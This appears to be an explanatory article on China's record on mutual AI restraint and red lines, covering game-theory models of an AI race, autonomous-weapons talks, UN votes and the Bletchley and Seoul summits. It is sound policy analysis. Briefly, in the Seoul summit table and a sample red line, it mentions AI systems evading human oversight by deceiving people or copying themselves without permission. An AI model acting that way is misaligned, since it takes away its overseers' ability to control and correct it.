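# China's positions on mutual AI restraint and red lines in international forums

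## What would count as mutual restraint, and who speaks for China

Mutual restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which rival states each hold back from something they could do with the technology, on condition that the other does too. For the two leading AI powers, the question is whether China would slow its work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, if it could verify that the United States had slowed its own.

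The evidence is mostly documentary. Since 2023 China has signed some international statements on AI risk and declined others. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and leading Chinese scientists have endorsed limits that no AI system should cross. By December 2026 Beijing had rejected American calls for a slowdown but had opened a dialogue on AI with Washington. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, supports a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China. If Chinese leaders privately hold the same position about a freeze that includes the United States, both countries could go on racing while both would rather stop. If they do not, an American pause would mainly give away a lead.

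### Kinds of restraint

Four different things go by the name of restraint, and they differ a great deal in what they cost.

*Restraint on use* is a promise not to use a technology in a certain way. For example, a government might promise that no AI system will ever decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Its armed forces could keep that promise and still train any model they liked.

*Restraint on development* is a promise not to build, train or improve certain systems, or to do so more slowly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called in its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). A *slowdown*, a deliberate reduction in the pace at which the most capable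 models improve, is a milder form of this restraint.

A *red line* is a capability an AI system must never have, a behaviour it must never show, or a way nobody may use it. An example is "No AI system may copy itself to other computers without human approval." A red line limits nothing until a system comes near it, so a government can sincerely endorse one and keep accelerating AI development. It restrains development only if developers must stop when tests show that a system is close to the line.

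Some agreements only commit governments to talk or to warn each other, such as a promise to call the other government when an AI agent gets out of control. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries including China recorded their concern about catastrophic risks, is closer to this kind of agreement than to those described above. Roussel and colleagues list it among the signs that governments take loss of control more seriously than before. That seems a fair reading of governments' perceptions, but the declaration did not slow the development of any model.

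A state gives up almost nothing by renouncing a use of AI it never wanted, whereas slowing AI development means sacrificing economic growth, military options and perhaps national standing. Signing a pledge against an unwanted use is therefore weak evidence of whether a state would agree to a slowdown.

### What each kind of text binds

The form of a text matters as much as its content. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. Parties must perform it in good faith. Their obligations are reciprocal, because if one party commits a serious breach, the other may suspend its own. Most diplomacy on AI involves texts with less legal force than a treaty.

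| Text | Who stands behind it | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that consent to it | Those states, in law |
| UN General Assembly resolution | The states that support it | Nobody in law; it recommends, and a recorded vote shows where each state stood |
| Declaration | The governments that endorse it | Usually nobody in law; a public political promise |
| Joint statement | Two or a few governments, in agreed words | Usually nobody in law; a political promise to a named partner |
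| One-sided readout | One government, describing a meeting | Nobody; it shows what that government wants known |
| Experts' consensus statement | The individuals who sign | No government |

The order below the top row is looser than a table suggests. One sentence that two presidents have agreed word for word may constrain them more than a long declaration with dozens of signatories, because each has a counterpart who will complain. (The UN Security Council can also adopt resolutions that bind every member, but China and the United States each hold a veto there.)

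A document's title can also mislead readers about whether it is binding. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that states often choose the word "declaration" because they do not mean to create obligations, but it notes that the 1984 Joint Declaration between China and Britain on Hong Kong is a treaty. A declaration is binding if the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, which can be determined only from its wording and the circumstances.

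After a meeting, each side publishes its own readout, and the two may differ. It is reasonably safe to attribute a commitment to both governments if it appears in both readouts, but one that appears only in the American readout is an American claim about China.

### Whose words commit the Chinese state

Under Article 7 of the United Nations convention on the law of treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can conclude a treaty without showing special credentials. In China these are the president, the premier and the minister of foreign affairs. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host country, and a delegate accredited to an international organisation can adopt the text of a treaty there. China's mission to the UN has the second role, and it also casts the country's votes and explains them. A commerce or science minister normally needs a written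 authorisation, known as full powers.

These rules cover treaties. Political texts have no equivalent list, and the best guides are rank and subject. The foreign ministry sets out China's diplomatic position. The science ministry deals with research policy and international scientific cooperation. The commerce ministry handles export controls and trade talks, so it would play a large part in any bargain involving chips. None of them could plausibly agree to slow national AI development on its own authority. In a system as centralised as China's, that decision would almost certainly lie with Xi, who leads both the Communist Party and the state.

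State advisers, typically scholars who sit on government expert committees, can carry ideas into the ministries and explain official thinking to foreigners, but they cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. The independent scientists who sign statements with Western colleagues cannot do so either, and many of them work at state universities, so their independence is relative. Their signatures show what serious Chinese experts believe and what the authorities will tolerate.

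Chinese responses in September 2026 to an essay by Amodei illustrate the difference. The essay argued for a global slowdown and for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times had already dismissed the essay in an editorial. It then published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese experts argued that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

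Only Guo was stating the government's position, even if officials agreed with everything the experts and the newspaper said. But Guo was responding to a company executive's essay, not to an American government offer of a reciprocal slowdown, so the answer doesn't show how Beijing would treat such an offer.

### When restraint pays

Whether a government should want restraint depends on what it expects the other side to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can illustrate this. Suppose the United States and China each either restrain themselves or race. Each gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. If only one restrains, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. In each cell, the American payoff comes first.

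| Racing alone pays 3 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

China does better to restrain (4) than to race (3) if it expects the United States to restrain, but better to race (2) than to restrain alone (1) if it expects the United States to race. Let *p* be the probability China assigns to American restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this kind of situation a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or a coordination game.

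Change one number, so that racing alone pays 5:

| Racing alone pays 5 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is 1 more than restraint at every value of *p*. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because China would still do better by racing even if it were certain of American restraint.

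Much of the academic argument is about which payoff table is right. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone loses. That definition leaves out the danger of an AI disaster, so the result follows largely from how security is defined.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, adds the danger of racing back into the analysis. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and if either accelerates, both lose *c*. If *x* is the chance that a cautious country still beats a hasty one, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains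 (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting *c*. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at one quarter, that gain is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 2 and a coordination game if *c* is above 2.

The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates that a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make mutual restraint stable if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good.

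Verification does a different job in each game. In the trust dilemma, it raises *p* by giving each side grounds to believe that the other is holding back. The payoffs stay the same, and no punishment is needed because neither side wants to cheat on a partner that complies. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only for a side that is sufficiently sure its rival is also constrained. The checks can be imperfect. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that the required probability falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable. If both countries got 10 from mutual restraint in the first table instead of 4, *p* would have to exceed only 12.5%.

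In the prisoner's dilemma, information helps only if somebody acts on it. Suppose the two countries choose again every few months, with an 80% chance each time that the contest continues. Steady restraint is then worth 20 on average. A cheat collects 5 a round until the other side notices, and 2 a round once both are racing. If the other side notices after one round, cheating is worth 13. After four rounds it is worth 18.9, and after five it is worth 20.1, slightly more than restraint. So an inspection system for this game has to be quick as well as accurate. Even this may be too optimistic. Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of human-level AI could end the contest in any round, and a country that has already won has little to fear from retaliation.

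Inspection also carries risks for the country being inspected. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger that country. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence projects could meet both conditions, partly because such projects would need conspicuously large data centres, but that control of AI in general would probably fail. A slowdown of frontier models falls between these two cases, because offices, laboratories and armies use the same models.

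Both tables also treat the two countries as equals, which is their least realistic feature. Roussel and colleagues model a leader and a laggard, with a 15% risk of disaster for whoever races. By their formula, when the prize is winner-takes-all and technical uncertainty is low, evenly matched countries each do best to match the other's pause once disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, the laggard's threshold rises to about 3.6, while the leader will match a pause however mild the disaster. A country that is behind therefore needs to fear AI more before it will stop. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds, arguing that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

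All these payoffs exist in the minds of leaders. Washington might see a 3 where Beijing sees a 5, and the RAND model assumes away exactly that disagreement. China's signatures, votes and refusals are useful mainly as clues to the number Beijing sees, and four questions help to judge how much any one of them reveals:

1. **Whom does it bind?** A state, a ministry, or only the people who signed.
2. **What does it limit?** A use, the development of a system, a red-line behaviour, or nothing beyond a duty to talk.
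3. **On what condition?** A promise may hold regardless of what others do, or only while the other side accepts comparable limits.
4. **How can the other side check it?** If the only answer is the word of the government that made the promise, it does little to raise *p*.

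## Autonomous weapons: a ban on use but not on development, from 2018

China was proposing limits on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, well before governments began issuing joint statements on frontier AI in 2023. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose separate protocols ban or restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts on the subject. Any interested state can attend the group, as can UN agencies and registered campaign groups. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block a text.

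### The position of April 2018

On 13 April 2018, the last day of a week of talks, the Chinese delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When campaigners asked how far the ban would go, the delegation replied that China supported a ban on use, but not on development or production, as Wareham (2018) records in *Report on Activities*, an account of the session for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign added China, with an asterisk, to its list of countries calling for a ban, which then stood at 26.

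Even with this qualification, China's position differed from those of the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all rejected negotiations on new law that week.

A ban on use alone does little to stop an arms race. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but several of its parties kept stockpiling them for decades, until later treaties also banned development and production. Autonomous weapons would be even harder to control with a ban on use, because the same drone may fly with or without human supervision depending on its software. A government could comply in peacetime while keeping the autonomous mode ready to switch on as soon as a war began.

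On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kania (2018) took the timing as a sign that the commitment would not stop Beijing from building such weapons. Kania is surely right, but the contest doesn't show that China broke its word, since the delegation had left development out of the offer.

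Kania also found that China's position had shifted. In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on the use of these weapons, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers. In the paper it submitted in April 2018, it did not express that support and warned against any prejudged outcome "which may impede the development of AI technology." But a few days later its delegation called for a ban.

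### Prudence without limits: the 2021 paper

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covered military AI in general, not only autonomous weapons. China submitted it to the convention's review conference that December. China called on countries, "especially major countries", to develop and apply military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" and to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It said regulation would help to "safeguard global strategic stability, prevent arms race and alleviate humanitarian concerns".

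The ministry described preventing an arms race as a benefit of regulation, but it proposed no limits on the number of weapons, their capabilities or the pace of development. It assumed that countries would keep "developing advanced weapon systems". Its words about absolute advantage would also have applied more to the United States than to China if the United States was ahead, as most people assumed in 2021.

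The ministry addressed restraint on development in one sentence, writing that countries "need to enhance self-restraint on AI research and development activities". China repeated the idea in 2022, so it was deliberate. But each country decides on self-restraint for itself, and the ministry did not propose a mutual slowdown. It did not specify which research should stop, make one country's restraint conditional on another's, or suggest how anyone could verify it. It also opposed "man-made barriers in the field of science and technology", which is almost certainly a complaint about export controls.

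The ministry was firmer on human control, saying that relevant weapons "must be under human control". It added that "efforts must be made" to ensure that people could suspend them at any time, which is weaker than requiring that people be able to do so.

### What the 2022 definition would ban

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is its most precise text on the subject. It divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable weapons, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. Unacceptable weapons have the same five characteristics that China listed in April 2018.

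Two hypothetical weapons, both running fixed software, show what the definition covers. The first is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. It searches for radar signals and dives on their source, and its operator can call it back until the dive begins. The second is a swarm of fifty armed drones sent to destroy any armoured vehicle in a valley. It has no radio link after launch, so nobody can recall it.

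| Characteristic | Recallable munition | Swarm without recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality: a sufficient lethal charge and means of delivering it | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | No, if supervision counts as control | Yes |
| No termination: once started, nobody can stop it | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No | No |
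| Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No |

China proposed a legal ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics". The munition has one of them, or two on a strict view of autonomy, so it is clearly outside the ban. The swarm has three, so it is also outside. It might mistake a farmer's tractor for a tank and kill the driver, but it does not attack "regardless of" targets, because it searches for a particular class of them. The ban would cover the swarm only if it attacked everything it encountered and also taught itself abilities that its makers had not expected.

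Few armed forces would want such a weapon. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would cover only weapons that nobody could lawfully use. China wrote that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" these five, so more could be added. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, each addition would make the ban narrower.

The swarm is not acceptable either, because China describes acceptable weapons as always under human control and possible to suspend at any time. The swarm therefore fits neither category, and the same would be true of many of the weapons that worry campaigners most. Dropping the last two characteristics would close much of this gap. A ban on lethal weapons that operate without human control and that nobody can stop would cover the swarm but not the munition.

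Other governments were considering a proposal to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, which observes the talks, contrasts this proposal with China's "package" of five characteristics. Under the proposed rule, it would at least matter whether a commander who launches a swarm and then loses all contact with it is still in control.

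It is also unclear whether China still meant to ban only use. The 2022 paper refers to an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", which could include a ban on building them. But China again took as its model the blinding lasers protocol, which bans the use and transfer of those weapons but not their development or production. For acceptable weapons, China wanted each country to choose its own measures and how to implement them. It proposed no inspections for either category.

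### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes on the draft before the full Assembly does. The figures below are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | Abstained in committee |
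| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Did not vote against in the Assembly |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Abstained in the Assembly |

The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records China's first abstention. The figure for the full Assembly that year comes from a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. For 2024, the United Nations summary names the three opponents (Belarus, North Korea and Russia) but none of the 15 states that abstained, so it shows only that China did not vote no. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists China as abstaining again in 2025, alongside Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the total in favour of the latest resolution, in autumn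 2026, but that total does not show how China voted.

A government that had wanted a ban since 2018 could have voted for all three of these resolutions without giving up any weapons. The first requested a report from the UN secretary-general. The second created a new round of consultations in New York, open to all states. The third called on the convention's members to complete the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

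China explained its 2025 vote in committee, but Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the explanation without summarising it. The 2022 paper suggests two likely objections. China called the definition "the key" to any practical controls, and the resolutions went ahead without one. It also wanted talks on its two categories to stay within the Geneva group's mandate, whereas the Assembly was opening a second forum. Iran cited the lack of a clear definition as one of its reasons for abstaining in 2023, so at least one other state had raised the first objection.

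Russia has opposed new law throughout. According to the official record of the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), its delegate rejected both a binding treaty and any moratorium on development or use, and argued that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. The United States voted for that year's resolution but said it was too early to negotiate a binding treaty, and preferred to clarify how existing law applies. By 2025 it was voting against such resolutions. China's stated position is therefore closer to a ban than Russia's or the United States'.

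The Geneva talks have not forced China to show how far its position has moved. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the convention's members told the expert group in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and in September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the resulting draft was good enough to start negotiations. In November 2026 a review conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Associated Press, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) added Israel. Neither report names China as an obstacle, but China was also not among the seven countries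 that had proposed opening negotiations. Because the talks run by consensus, China could keep any objections to itself if it expected other governments to object.

### A shield for China's programmes, or a workable minimum

Kania argues that a ban on weapons as extreme as those in the definition would be mostly symbolic and would implicitly legitimise everything short of them, including highly autonomous weapons that can tell one target from another or that have an off switch. She points out that in 2011 the Chinese military's own dictionary defined AI weapons far more broadly, as those that automatically pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets. A weapon that can distinguish targets, as the military's definition requires, falls outside the diplomats' definition. Kania also suggests that Beijing may have hoped to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics are more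 sensitive to the issue.

A study quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* concludes that the definition "sets an extremely high threshold", but the Chinese diplomats interviewed for it did not consider the definition narrow. They expected rapid progress to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. China also made a practical case for starting small, arguing in 2022 that the technology has both civilian and military uses and that agreement would become harder as the discussion widened. In a forum where everyone must consent, a ban limited to the most extreme weapons may be the only one possible.

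The delegates' argument is weaker than it looks, because China's ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, and a lethal weapon with no human oversight may have only two. The narrow ban also failed to win over the United States or Russia. If China had meant the definition as a starting point, it would probably have broadened it as drones improved, but the list was the same in 2022 as in 2018. In November 2025, China was still presenting its earlier position papers to the convention's members as evidence of a "responsible and constructive approach" (China, 2025).

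None of this proves that the drafters set out to protect particular weapons. Kania herself doubts that the Chinese military would use fully autonomous lethal weapons, because its command culture values central control and it hesitates to give even its own officers much independence. If she is right, China offered to give up something it did not want. Offering to ban lethal weapons that operate without human control and cannot be stopped would be a bigger concession, because it would rule out some swarms that Chinese forces might plausibly want. China could still propose such a ban fairly safely as long as it could rely on the United States and Russia to refuse.

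## The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul summit, 2023–2024

In October 2023, two weeks before Britain hosted the first international summit on frontier AI, China set out a position on governing AI as a whole, whereas the Geneva talks had concerned a single military use. Xi Jinping announced this Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within days, China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the secretary-general (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). Because China wrote the initiative alone, it is a better guide to what Beijing wanted than the compromise texts that followed.

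### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that organisations that research and develop AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The initiative contains no test of whether a system is under control and does not require any developer to stop. Read strictly, though, the clause on human control is a red line on development, because it would bar developers from building systems they could not keep under control. On military AI, China repeated its 2021 call for prudence almost word for word.

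China was much more specific about its right to build AI. It called for every state, whatever its size or political system, to have the same right to develop and use the technology. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress, and opposed disrupting the global supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". American limits on chip exports are the obvious target, though China did not name the United States. NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) reported that Washington had announced restrictions that year on sales of Nvidia's H800 and A800 chips, and that many Chinese developers relied on Nvidia.

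The clause on equal rights probably matters more for a slowdown than the one on human control. If both countries froze their best models, the United States would keep its lead, and China could object that the freeze denied it an equal right to develop AI. A common ceiling, such as the same limit on the computing power used to train any model, would be easier to reconcile with the clause because it would stop the leader first. China would also have grounds to demand an end to the chip controls in return for agreeing. The initiative proposes neither a freeze nor a ceiling, so this is only an inference from its principles.

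Xi's initiative also called for making AI technologies available to the public on open-source terms. This would help verification because anyone can download and test an openly released model, so American experts could measure for themselves what Chinese developers had achieved. But it would also hurt verification, because nobody can recall such a model, and developers in third countries could keep improving their copies while China and the United States held back.

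China supported UN discussions on a new international institution to govern AI, and it wanted a gradual approach and decisions by consensus. Such an institution could in principle supervise a slowdown, but if it worked by consensus, any member could block a decision, as in Geneva.

### The dispute over inviting China

In September 2023 James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, announced that Britain had invited China to the summit at Bletchley Park. He argued that the government could not protect the public from AI risks if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, as VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reported. The timing was awkward because news had just emerged that a parliamentary researcher had been arrested on suspicion of spying for China. Chinese state media were already complaining that China might not be allowed to participate fully, as in China Daily's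 *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023).

The loudest objections came from within the governing Conservative Party. Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, asked him to cancel the invitation and argued that no reasonable person would expect China to honour anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement". Sunak answered that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. But *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that the government planned to admit Chinese officials only on the first day and keep the second for "like-minded" countries.

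China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley summit. Wu shared the stage at the opening session with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, whose department ran the export controls on chips. In *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) described an appearance of harmony between the two rivals.

Wu's speech closely followed Xi's initiative. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes Wu as saying, "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control," and reports that he called for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk. Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters that Wu also said countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that developers should share it on open-source terms. As a vice-minister repeating the president's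 published wording, Wu was certainly stating the official position, but was unlikely to have authority to negotiate over it.

China gave the event a different emphasis for readers at home and in developing countries. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, an article by the state news agency Xinhua, reported that the delegation had promoted Xi's initiative and urged a larger role for developing countries. It does not mention catastrophic risk or the declaration that China endorsed that day. Xinhua may have filed the article before the British published the text, so the omission is weak evidence of reluctance.

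### What went ahead without China

On the second day, 2 November, ministers held one meeting and a smaller group of leaders and companies held another. Britain did not list China among the participants in the ministers' meeting, and Wu was not in the group photograph. The next day, China's science ministry said Wu had attended, The Japan Times (2023) reported. *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes China as invited only to the ministerial meeting at both of the first two summits. Wu probably did attend the ministers' meeting, and Britain probably preferred not to publicize it.

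The summit's most practical result came from the leaders' meeting, where ten countries, the European Union and a group of Western companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for dangers to national security and society. Governments would ensure that outsiders tested these models before and after release, and would share results where it was safe. Under the plan, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments would work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company took part.

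Britain did not invite China to the Bletchley session that agreed the testing plan, the nearest thing at the summit to verification, so China's absence from the plan should not be counted as a refusal. How Beijing would have responded to an offer of mutual testing is unknown. In the spring of 2024, three of the four major developers that had promised access before release had yet to give it to Britain's new AI Safety Institute, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites. This gave Chinese officials some reason to doubt that Western companies would keep their promises.

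### The text that China endorsed

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. Its strongest warning is that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments traced the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might do things its makers did not want. They noted that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that AI might amplify disinformation.

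China had therefore agreed that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe by accident, and not only in the hands of terrorists. This matters because, in the RAND model of the race, a country that expects a large enough loss from hasty development does best to hold back if its rival does. By signing the declaration, the Chinese government accepted that such a loss was possible, but the wording doesn't reveal how probable or how large Chinese leaders thought it was.

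The governments set themselves modest goals. They would identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. They would also develop "respective risk-based policies", collaborating "as appropriate" and accepting that approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. This left each government free to set its own policy, as China had wanted for the regulation of "acceptable" autonomous weapons.

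The declaration says companies at the frontier have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. The governments encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, as far as the context allowed. The declaration leaves developers free to test their own products and does not ask them to hand their models to anyone, so CSIS overstates it in describing this as a call on developers to submit their models for safety testing.

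The declaration was a political promise by governments, including China's, and was not legally binding. It committed its signatories to study the problem and keep talking, but it did not prohibit any use of AI, limit capabilities, set a threshold at which work must stop or require a pause. Because it restrained nobody, China had no need to make its support conditional on the United States going first. The declaration also gave no government the right to inspect or test another's models. Truss's worry about Chinese compliance mattered little, because the text contained almost nothing that a government could break.

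Participants discussed stronger measures. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists a suggestion that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and require it to pass through "gates" before release. Another suggestion was that governments should test models early in training, when there is still time to stop. Either could have led to restraint on development, but participants left both for later summits. The British chair did not record who raised or opposed these ideas, so China's view of them at the time is unknown.

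The summit's scientific report may have been more useful for restraint than the declaration. All the countries present welcomed a "State of the Science" review of frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries. A shared assessment could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, though it does little for verification because it cannot show either government what the other is secretly building.

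### Seoul: thresholds, but no Chinese signature

Six months later, South Korea and Britain hosted a second, smaller summit. Leaders met online on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in Seoul the next day. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which came out of the leaders' meeting, again did not include China. Its parties were the same ten countries, with the European Union, that had agreed the testing plan at Bletchley. They promised cooperation "based in openness, transparency, and reciprocity", but only among themselves.

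China attended the ministers' meeting at the AI Seoul Summit but did not sign the resulting *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which was much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | Severe risk if a model could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons |
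| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control" | Severe risk if a model could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission |
| Thresholds | None | A plan to identify the point at which risks would be severe without mitigations, with proposals due before the next summit |
| Outside evaluation | Companies responsible for testing; no mention of outside evaluators | Governments to promote credible external evaluations of models that could pose severe risks |
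| Duty to stop | None | None |
| China | Endorsed | Attended, did not sign |

The Seoul ministers described some of the capabilities that a red line would have to cover, but they did not draw one. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported that the countries would identify the points at which risks became "unacceptable" without safeguards, but the ministers' own word was "severe", and they did not say what a government should do when a model reached that level. They promised risk-management frameworks only for models that are "commercially or publicly available", which would exclude a model that an army built for itself or that a company used only in its own laboratories. A government could therefore have signed the statement and still raced to develop more advanced AI.

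Why China did not sign is unclear. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* offers no reason and stresses that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and joined the discussion of safety. The Independent likewise reported the missing signature without an explanation. The absence stands out more in the account by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024). The ministry names 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' sessions, and China is the only one of them missing from the list of those that adopted the statement. (Brazil and Ireland had also endorsed Bletchley and did not sign in Seoul, but neither is on the ministry's list of main participants.)

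One possibility is that China objected to the substance. External evaluations and common thresholds could lead to foreign scrutiny of Chinese models, and the Seoul text lacks Bletchley's reassurances about different national circumstances. Another is that China objected to the process. The ministers gave a "unique role" to AI safety institutes, which were then growing in number among what CSIS called "advanced democratic countries", and the leaders of those countries had met without China the day before. China had just denounced exclusive groups, so this may have been reason enough to object. The language on human rights is a less convincing explanation, because China had accepted similar language at Bletchley, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed in Seoul.

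These are all guesses, so the missing signature is poor evidence that China rejects thresholds, just as its Bletchley endorsement is poor evidence that it would accept a slowdown. China also continued to take part in this kind of diplomacy. It endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in Paris in 2025, and held an AI dialogue with Britain in Beijing in May 2026. The head of the foreign ministry's arms control department co-chaired that dialogue for China, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026).

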